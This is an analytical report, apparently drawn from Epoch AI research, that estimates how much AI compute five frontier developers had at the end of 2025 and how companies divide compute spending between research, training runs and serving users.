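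Epoch AI released a model for each of these five developers on September 3, 2026. The models estimate the computing power available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. A chip counts as "used" if it is working and available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle.

| Developer | Median (thousand H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
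| OpenAI | 1,740 | 1,250–2,190 | 1.7 | OpenAI's own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,580 | 1,010–2,550 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,720 | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,640 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 635 | 587–787 | 1.3 | Chip counts at known sites |

### OpenAI

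Of the five companies, only OpenAI has published its total power capacity over several years. Friar gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 to support her argument that the company's revenue grows in step with its compute. OpenAI's chart shows these as year-end values and labels the 2025 figure an estimate.

The figures are rounded too heavily to give a precise growth rate. Epoch AI measured the bars in the chart, but they match the rounded labels and so add no precision. Rounding hardly matters for 1.9 gigawatts, but 0.2 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Growth over the two years, which Friar put at 9.5-fold, could therefore have been anywhere from 7.4-fold to 13-fold. The Information reported 230 megawatts for the start of 2024, which would make the growth about 8.3-fold.

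A reader can come close to the estimate of 1.74 million H100e by hand, using the ratio of chips in Epoch AI's model, which is about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025:

1. At 1,453 watts each, 1.48 Hoppers need 2,150 watts. One Blackwell needs 2,090, which makes 4,240 watts for the group.
2. The group delivers 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.
3. Epoch AI's central figure for OpenAI's IT power is 1,950 megawatts, and 1,950 × 945 = 1.84 million H100e.

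This estimate is 6% above the published median, mainly because the ratio leaves out OpenAI's older A100s. An A100 needs about 926 watts of IT power and is less than a third as fast as an H100, so a megawatt of A100s provides only about 340 H100e. If A100s took up 100 to 200 of the 1,950 megawatts, the total would be between 1.72 and 1.78 million H100e.

The same change in chips explains why OpenAI's computing power grew much faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years. OpenAI had roughly 515 H100e per disclosed megawatt in 2023, rising to more than 900 by the end of 2025.

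Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of new chips resembled Nvidia's sales mix, which is hard to check. OpenAI may have received Blackwells earlier than most customers, in which case the estimate is too low. The deployment lag, which determines how many Blackwells were running by December, is also uncertain. That uncertainty alone could put the fleet's efficiency 17% below or 16% above the central value.

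It is also uncertain what OpenAI means by a gigawatt. The Information reported that OpenAI had expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 gigawatts. If that was facility power and the 1.9 gigawatts was IT power, the ratio between them (the PUE) would be a plausible 1.26, and Epoch AI's reading would be right. But the 1.9 gigawatts may be lower because OpenAI missed its target.

If OpenAI was actually quoting facility power, the total would be up to about 30% smaller, or roughly 1.2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The later documentation gives just over 1 million H100e in that case.

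Epoch AI's spending-based model is a useful test because it doesn't require power figures or a chip mix. It starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, the annual run rate was about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025.

Dividing the second run rate by the 8,760 hours in a year and by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.64 million H100e gives a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That is slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year rentals in August 2025. The two models therefore agree for 2025 without assuming an unusual price, although the spending model has a wider 90% interval, from 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e.

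The spending model's estimate of 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024 implies a price of about $2.30 an hour for each H100e. OpenAI would have had to pay about $3 an hour for the same spending rate to match the power model's estimate of 384,000. H100s rented for around $3 an hour in 2023 but for not much more than $2 during 2024. The two estimates may differ because OpenAI signed expensive contracts early, because its spending rose mostly in late 2025, or because the reported sums include more than chips.

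Epoch AI prefers the power model for both years because OpenAI disclosed the power directly. That seems reasonable, but the growth rate is still somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power model and 3.2-fold according to the spending model.

### Anthropic

The main evidence on Anthropic's compute comes from a memo that a competitor, OpenAI, sent its investors in spring 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". taekim describes the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It also told investors that its lead over Anthropic was widening.

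Outsiders don't know how OpenAI arrived at these figures, or whether it meant IT power. Epoch AI allows for both problems with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then has to deal with a more varied fleet than OpenAI's, since Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips and TPUs deliver about the same computing power per watt, so Epoch AI treats them as one group. With its median values, the calculation is:

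1. Anthropic has 1,377 megawatts of IT power, of which Trainium2 chips take up 52%, or 716 megawatts.
2. At 754 H100e per megawatt, the Trainium2 chips provide 540,000 H100e.
3. The other 661 megawatts, at 977 H100e per megawatt, provide 646,000.
4. The total is about 1.19 million H100e.

Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the total only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. An error in the power figure matters far more, because it changes the total by the same percentage.

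Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, gives a minimum for Anthropic's compute. Its largest campus is at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), were running at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi, which at least one industry analyst links to Anthropic, had about 200,000 H100e more. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at the two sites. Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere, so a total of more than a million H100e is plausible.

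However, this is only a partial check on the model. Epoch AI used Rainier's size to set the Trainium share, so the model's 540,000 H100e of Trainium chips was bound to roughly match it. Rainier also can't be used to check the other half of the fleet. Amazon did at least have enough Trainium2 chips. Its 1.4 million chips would together draw about 1.2 gigawatts, and Anthropic would need a little under 60% of them.

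Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with 1.4 gigawatts. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but its power in the memo is 74% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's motive to understate Anthropic's power can't explain the gap, because a higher true figure would widen it.

Rapid growth late in the year is one possible explanation. Under Epoch AI's central assumption about the timing, Anthropic was spending about $11.3 billion a year by the end of 2025, which fits the roughly $3.3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026. But for 1.19 million H100e, that rate comes to $1.08 per H100e-hour, well below the rental prices in SemiAnalysis's survey.

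The remaining difference could come from Trainium chips and TPUs, which cost less than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although a cloud company might not pass all of that saving on to Anthropic. If Anthropic paid $1.45, in the middle of the surveyed range, its run rate would have bought about 890,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The spending evidence suggests that the true number is probably below 1.19 million.

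For 2024, Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic and relies on spending alone. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion that year. Steady growth between the two annual totals would put the run rate at about $4 billion at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI thinks growth was probably somewhat faster in 2025 and uses $3.58 billion. With a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, the estimate is:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

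The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Both the timing of the growth and the price are uncertain. Anthropic probably got discounts for long contracts and cheaper chips, but its bill may have included services other than chip time.

Comparing the estimates for the two years suggests that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025. Part of that apparent growth may come from using a different method for each year. If both estimates were based on spending, with a price of $1.45 for 2025, the growth would be about 4.3-fold.

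### Google DeepMind and Meta

Epoch AI starts its estimate for Google DeepMind from chips instead of power or spending. Its central estimate is that Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. It is difficult to estimate how many of those were used for DeepMind's work or to run its Gemini models.

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. She did not say whether this meant half of the power, the money or the computing capacity. The Cloud half includes chips that outside customers rent, but it also includes Gemini when businesses use it. The other half covers DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with search, advertising and much else. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the Cloud half and 57%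 of the internal half:

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives 1.57 million H100e, almost the same as the published median of 1.58 million. Epoch AI's ranges for the two guesses are 20% to 60% and 40% to 80%. DeepMind would have 1.03 million H100e if both were at the low end and 2.39 million if both were at the high end. The two guesses therefore account for nearly the whole width of the final interval, so better data on Google's chips would hardly narrow it.

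Some evidence supports the guesses. Anthropic probably had a larger business serving companies than Google did, and its inference fleet was probably smaller than a million H100e. Epoch AI therefore reasons that business use of Gemini also took less than a million H100e, or about 60% of the Cloud half.

For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which was $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research. It estimates that AI research accounted for $15 to $20 billion a year by December. Alphabet doesn't publish how that spending is split between compute and staff. If half went to compute, for example, at the roughly $1 per H100e-hour that chips may cost Google, DeepMind would have had 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e for research and development alone.

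Both this calculation and an estimate by SemiAnalysis suggest that DeepMind's share of Google's internal compute may be higher than 57%. A 57% share comes to 975,000 H100e, which has to cover consumer products as well as research. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute, or 1.37 million H100e. But if Ashkenazi is right that half of Google's compute goes to internal use, that would leave only a tenth of the total for every other internal use, including advertising and search. Epoch AI notes this conflict but can't resolve it.

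Epoch AI uses a similar method for Meta. It estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e and that 74% were running, or 1.72 million. It assigns 52% of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, or about 892,000 H100e, and adds some rented capacity to reach a median of 996,000. The 52% share could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, which would give 570,000 to 1.4 million H100e before adding the rented capacity.

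Meta has given only indirect information about the split. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Core business also includes spending unrelated to AI, so generative AI could still have received half or more of the chips.

Suppose that 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 51% of the total went to its core business. The 30% that was not for AI belongs to the core business, so AI for recommendations accounts for only the other 21 points of that 51%. Generative AI would then have received 49% of the total, which is 70% of the AI spending, so Meta's statement rules out very little.

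The other evidence is also thin. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the AI lab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" but gave no number. Epoch AI describes the range it chose as rough.

Meta's rented chips matter much less. Meta had signed large contracts with cloud companies by the end of 2025, but most of that capacity was probably not yet available. In CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of Meta's rented capacity is 91,000 H100e,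 and it gives a 25% chance that Meta rented none.

The estimates for the end of 2024 are even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e, with an interval from 214,000 to 775,000, but calls the share of Google's fleet it assumed for DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess". Its estimate for Meta's lab is 248,000. A much lower figure is unlikely, because Meta had disclosed a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its frontier models.

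### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's chips are easier to count because nearly all of them are at two sites in Memphis, and SpaceX has described both in securities filings. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 276,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 had a first group of 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000 H100s, for a total of 554,000.

A second group of 110,000 Blackwells came online at Colossus 2 by April 2026, and the main uncertainty is whether some of them were already working on December 31. Satellite evidence suggests that they weren't, but Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some were. Chips at other sites and in rented clouds add between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI bases that range partly on SpaceX's accounts, which combine cloud rental with other infrastructure costs.

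Epoch AI has published two different estimates for SpaceXAI. Its documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e, while its announcement of September 9 gives 615,000, with an interval from 551,000 to 700,000. The low end of that interval is below the documentation's fixed minimum of 554,000, so the two estimates must come from different versions of the model, though Epoch AI's changelog lists no revision. The estimates differ by only 3%, which doesn't affect SpaceXAI's place in the ranking.

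### What counts as a developer's compute

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The developers may not control the chips that serve those customers, and may not be able to switch them to research.

Epoch AI uses each company's accounting to decide which chips to count. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the chips used, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales and pays for the chips, so Epoch AI counts them. The two totals are therefore less comparable than they look. Including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, though Epoch AI earlier gave an upper bound of 50%.

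For Anthropic, Epoch AI puts the share of compute that serves cloud partners' customers at roughly 10% in 2025. It works this out from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its partners as their share of revenue:

1. Anthropic reportedly gives its partners about half of the gross margin on these sales. With a margin between 40% and 80%, that is 20% to 40% of the revenue.
2. Sales through partners were therefore between $0.9 and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on about $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue.
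3. Inference took up less than half of Anthropic's compute, so the part that served these sales was roughly 10% of the total.

The estimate in the second step may be too low. In its separate work on company spending, Epoch AI uses a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025. At that margin, sales through partners would be $1.8 billion, or 40% of revenue, and the chips used for those sales would make up about 16% of Anthropic's compute.

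The published figures give Anthropic 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Excluding the partners' 10% share lowers this to 61%. If both totals include partners' chips, and Microsoft's add 25% to OpenAI's total, the figure is 55%. The narrower definition, which excludes partners' chips, is better for judging how much research a company could do, because the company can't reassign those chips. The broader definition, which includes them, is better for judging how widely people use the company's models.

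The 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo may also exclude chips that serve Anthropic's models for cloud partners, since OpenAI seems to leave the equivalent chips out of its own total. If so, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate omits compute that its definition is supposed to cover.

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI tries to count the compute used for frontier AI and basic research but not for the core business. It has no exact rule for cases such as video generation, and the categories may overlap if DeepMind does research that improves Google's advertising. The share of each company's compute that should count is so uncertain that a stricter definition would make little difference for now.

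These problems make parts of the ranking uncertain. Epoch AI's medians put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind by 10%, but if the errors in these estimates are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. The same calculation gives a more than 90% chance that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, and OpenAI's much greater fundraising in 2025 makes that even more likely.

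### Shares of the world's AI compute

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. It is fairer to compare this total with the chips that were running than with the 20 million that chipmakers had sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the deployment lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

With a lag of one quarter, the five developers had 38% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI had 11%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18%. If the lag was two quarters, the five had about 47%, so they used less than half in either case. The 47% figure takes into account that a longer lag also means fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Without that correction, the share would be just over half.

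Epoch AI doesn't have a full account of who used the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and the recommendation systems at Meta and Google. Models for images, sound, biology and robotics also need chips.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute was rising, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, but Epoch AI illustrates, without forecasting, what would happen if this continued. Two companies that together started with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

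### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has not published estimates for the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent much more this year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI researcher Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown even faster than OpenAI's, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

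If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's total triples again, their combined share will rise from 18% to 24%. If the world's total grows only 2.25-fold, as the chip sales trend suggests, their share will rise to about a third.

AI companies have announced future capacity much larger than these fleets. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. The contracted capacity will arrive over several years, so it can't be added to the power that either company uses now.

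SpaceX rents chips to other AI companies, which makes its own lab's compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the two Colossus sites at around 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. From October, Google was due to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, which would amount to about 280,000 H100e. Unless SpaceX added more chips by then, SpaceXAI would have little more than 800,000 H100e left.

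OpenAI's chip mix is also changing. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud provider TensorWave over six years. OpenAI also has agreements to use Trainium chips and a chip it is developing with Broadcom. Epoch AI could ignore these chips for 2025, but a model based only on Nvidia's sales will become less accurate as OpenAI starts using them.

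Anthropic has begun to lease data centers that partners will build and manage for it. Rent over the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If Anthropic is the only tenant, outsiders will be able to attribute those buildings to it more confidently than they can attribute a share of another company's campus.

Estimates from spending, however, have become less reliable because prices now vary so much. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the price of a long contract in 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the prices it actually pays. It was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, which would pay for about 3.1 million H100e at $1.45 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors,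 2026) puts the company's short-term compute at $5.0 billion for the quarter, about half of its compute bill. If that half cost $4.50 an hour and the rest $1.45, Anthropic would have had about 2.1 million H100e.

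## Estimating how companies divide compute between research, training and serving users

The best evidence of how a developer divides its compute between research and serving customers is financial, because companies track what they spend on compute and, to some extent, what they used it for. Chip counts and satellite images don't show this division.

### Uses of compute and lines in the accounts

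Epoch AI separates inference for users from R&D compute, which has several parts:

- experiments, from small tests of an idea to the large "derisking runs" that prepare for a final training run;
- the generation of synthetic data;
- the training of models that the company never releases;
- final training runs, including post-training.

An engineer might call the generation of synthetic data inference, but it counts as R&D compute because its purpose is to develop another model.

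Company accounts use categories that can mix compute with other costs. "Research and development" combines compute with researchers' pay, and "cost of revenue" can include expenses other than chips. Free users are also treated differently from one measure to another. OpenAI's internal "compute margin" subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, by contrast, does not count compute for free users as a marketing cost when it estimates the company's profits.

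Accounting choices can shift large sums between expense categories. The journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited documents that OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025. The market research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference outside cost of revenue. Sales and marketing is a likely place, since those expenses rose from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion in a year.

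### From operations to dollars

Outsiders usually estimate a training run in FLOP, but companies report their R&D budgets in dollars. To compare the two, an estimator converts the run into chip-hours and multiplies by a rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in parentheses is the number of useful operations that one chip performs in an hour. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a value near the middle of that range, the calculation is:

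1. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, it performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour.
2. A run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 15.5 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $31 million.

The two ends of the FLOP range give estimates of $14 million and $70 million. At 30% utilization instead of 40%, the middle estimate would be $41 million.

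A rental price makes sense for a company that rents its chips, but it includes the cloud provider's profit, which a company like Google doesn't pay on its own hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, developed an alternative that charges each training run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more speed for the money. The leaked account of GPT-4, with 25,000 A100 chips running for about 95 days, provides an example:

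1. The chips, servers and network cost about $800 million to buy.
2. A100s had been available for about 21 months when training began, so the hardware was by then worth about $455 million.
3. The run used up 8.4% of that value, or $38 million.
4. The chips and their servers needed about 38 million kilowatt-hours, including cooling. At 8 cents each, that adds $3 million.

The total of $41 million is close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published. They estimated $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, although it took more compute than GPT-4. Their estimate for Gemini Ultra is lower partly because Google designs its own chips and so avoids Nvidia's markup.

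The cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average as the hardware method, even though Cottier and colleagues used the discounted price for a three-year contract where they could. They could compare their estimates with real costs for only two models, and each method was closer for one of them, so it's unclear which is better. Meta's developers logged a cost of $1.98 million for OPT-175B, for which the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the hardware method $0.7 million. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, probably cost about $1.2 million, and the cloud method gave $2 million and the hardware method $0.8 million. Cottier and colleagues consider their hardware estimates accurate only within a factor of three to four for Nvidia chips and five for Google's.

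They also estimated the cost of the staff who developed four of the models. GPT-4's technical report lists 284 contributors. If each spent 20% of a working year on the model, the median assumption, their work was equivalent to that of 57 full-time employees for a year. At a median of $330,000 per employee, including shares in the company, that would cost about $19 million. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the four models' development costs, but this result depends heavily on the guess about how much time each contributor spent.

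### OpenAI in 2024

Press reports gave three figures for OpenAI's compute spending in 2024: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. The figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so spending for the last quarter was projected.

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion charge, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion. Doubling is right only if the charge included no costs carried over from 2023. Without the doubling, R&D compute would be $4 billion.

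The assumption also affects estimates of OpenAI's chips. With the doubled figure, the three parts total $6.8 billion, the same amount that Epoch AI's spending model uses for 2024, so the model probably includes the doubling. With a total of $5.8 billion, the model's estimate for the end of 2024 would fall from 506,000 H100e to about 460,000. That would remove more than a third of the gap between the model's estimate and the one based on electrical power.

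To find out how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It shifted the period by a quarter because companies train models some months before releasing them. The runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

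Most of the $480 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the hardware estimate given earlier (40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days) at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle values give about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, a 90% interval runs from roughly $170 million to $900 million, or 3% to 18% of R&D compute. The 9.6% figure is therefore very uncertain, but final runs are a small part of R&D compute across the whole interval.

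Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on models such as BLOOM, for which about 63% of the compute went to smaller versions. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than ten times the cost of its final runs on R&D compute. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because a year's R&D budget also pays for basic research and for models that are never released. Still, applying the median of 2.2 to OpenAI's released models would have put its R&D compute at about $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

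### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's low share could have been peculiar to one company in one year. In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their prospectuses disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the cost of the companies' final training runs:

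1. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from October 2024 to September 2025. Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025.
2. As in the OpenAI estimate, Denain and Wu matched each period with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, that means all its releases in 2025.
3. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer had disclosed too little. They converted it into dollars with the formula above, assuming H800 chips, 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.
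4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each repetition used one price for all models, because market conditions affect them all, and treated utilization in the same way. Errors in these two inputs therefore don't cancel out between models.

The median share of final training runs was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, or about $32 million and $27 million.

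MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that the company has described mainly by comparison with its predecessor. KrASIA's *MiniMax finds its “aha moment”* mentions four times the training data and three times the parameters, but outsiders can't convert those ratios into FLOP without knowing the earlier model's size. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost $18 million (90% interval: $5 million to $51 million). They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, but revenue share is weak evidence of what one training run cost.

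Without the Hailuo models, the median share falls to 12.2%, or about $17 million. Adding $5 million for Hailuo 02 would raise it to 16%, and adding $51 million would raise it to 48%. The 12.2% figure underestimates the share for MiniMax's other models, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that went into them. If a third of the R&D compute was for Hailuo, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

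For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and they don't say which one produced their results. The geometric mean is about 10% for the first range and 3% for the second, so using the second makes this phase of training about three times as expensive. If reinforcement learning took 5% as many operations as pre-training, switching to the lower range would raise a model's total cost by about a fifth and Z.ai's share from 12% to 15%.

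For pre-training, the assumed utilization may be too low. DeepSeek achieved about 35%, the top of Denain and Wu's range, when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of chip. The middle of that range is 23%. If MiniMax and Z.ai were as efficient as DeepSeek, their final runs would have cost about a third less, and the shares would be roughly 15% and 8%.

The choice of period also affects these shares, because both companies' spending was growing fast. Of Z.ai's $216 million, $183 million fell in the first half of 2025. If Z.ai took two quarters to release a model instead of one, its final runs should be compared with an earlier year, when it spent much less, and their share would be close to a fifth. For MiniMax, the spending figures themselves conflict. Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover the first nine months of 2025 and the quarter before, but a separate comparison by Epoch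 AI, which cites the prospectus by page, gives $142 million of R&D compute for the nine months alone. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full twelve months, and the share of final runs was lower than 22.6%.

None of these corrections raises final training runs to half of R&D compute at either company. The finding that these runs account for less than half of the spending is therefore much more reliable than any of the percentages.

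### Spending in 2025

Outsiders have rough estimates of how four companies divided their compute between R&D and inference in 2025. The table gives these figures, which come from press reports and prospectuses, and includes OpenAI's 2024 figures for comparison.

| Company and period | R&D compute ($ millions) | Inference ($ millions) | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% |
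| OpenAI, 2025 | 7,900 | 8,400 | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

OpenAI's R&D figure for 2025 is its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending minus Sacra's estimate of inference spending. Epoch AI also describes that year's split as roughly even. The split changed from 2024 because usage grew. Inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Information, and OpenAI had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice.

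OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that it spent more on research than the table shows. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on all its cloud compute. Research and development made up $10.59 billion (62%) of the payments to Microsoft, and Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models. If all of it was for compute, OpenAI's R&D compute was at least a third higher than the table shows, not counting any research it did on chips from Oracle and CoreWeave. The audited figures deserve more weight than the press reports, although the documents don't establish that all the money was spent on chip time.

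Anthropic's division rests on projections that The Information reported in December 2025. The company expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch AI takes this as its R&D compute. Epoch AI infers the cost of inference from Anthropic's gross margin, which was 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion:

$4.5 billion × (1 − 40%) = $2.7 billion

This estimate counts the whole cost of revenue as compute, so it is too high if Anthropic had other costs of serving customers. The two parts add up to $6.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year. The match could confirm the estimate, or both numbers could come from the same projections. Anthropic's later IPO filing also shows most of its compute going to R&D.

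Inference took a smaller share of compute at MiniMax and Z.ai because they had few paying customers relative to the size of their research programs. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million, about a seventh of what it spent on R&D compute.

### Why dollars are not operations

A company that spends 10% of its R&D compute budget on final training runs probably performs more than 10% of its R&D operations in them. Denain and Wu point out that engineers work hard to keep every chip busy in a final run. During research, the company still pays for chips that sit idle between experiments, after jobs fail, and while researchers look for errors.

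Suppose final runs achieve 40% utilization and all other R&D work averages 20%. For every $100 of R&D compute, the $10 spent on final runs pays for as many operations as $20 of the other work. Final runs then account for 20 ÷ (20 + 90), or 18%, of the operations. If the other work averaged only 10% utilization, their share would be 31%. Outsiders don't know the average, so they can't reliably convert shares of spending into shares of FLOP.

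Spending is also hard to compare between companies because they pay different prices for the same amount of compute. Google may pay about $1 per H100e-hour for its own chips, while OpenAI's spending in 2025 implied a price of about $1.70. At those prices, if both spent $5 billion on compute for research, Google would get about 70% more of it.

### Why followers may need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Its competitors can learn which ones worked from publications and rumors, study the finished model, or train on text the model generates. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. If OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs and $4.5 billion on everything else, a competitor that already knew what to train could in theory match the results for about a tenth of the total.

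MiniMax and Z.ai have good reason to save on experiments, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two of them combined, according to Epoch AI. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction. They also cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

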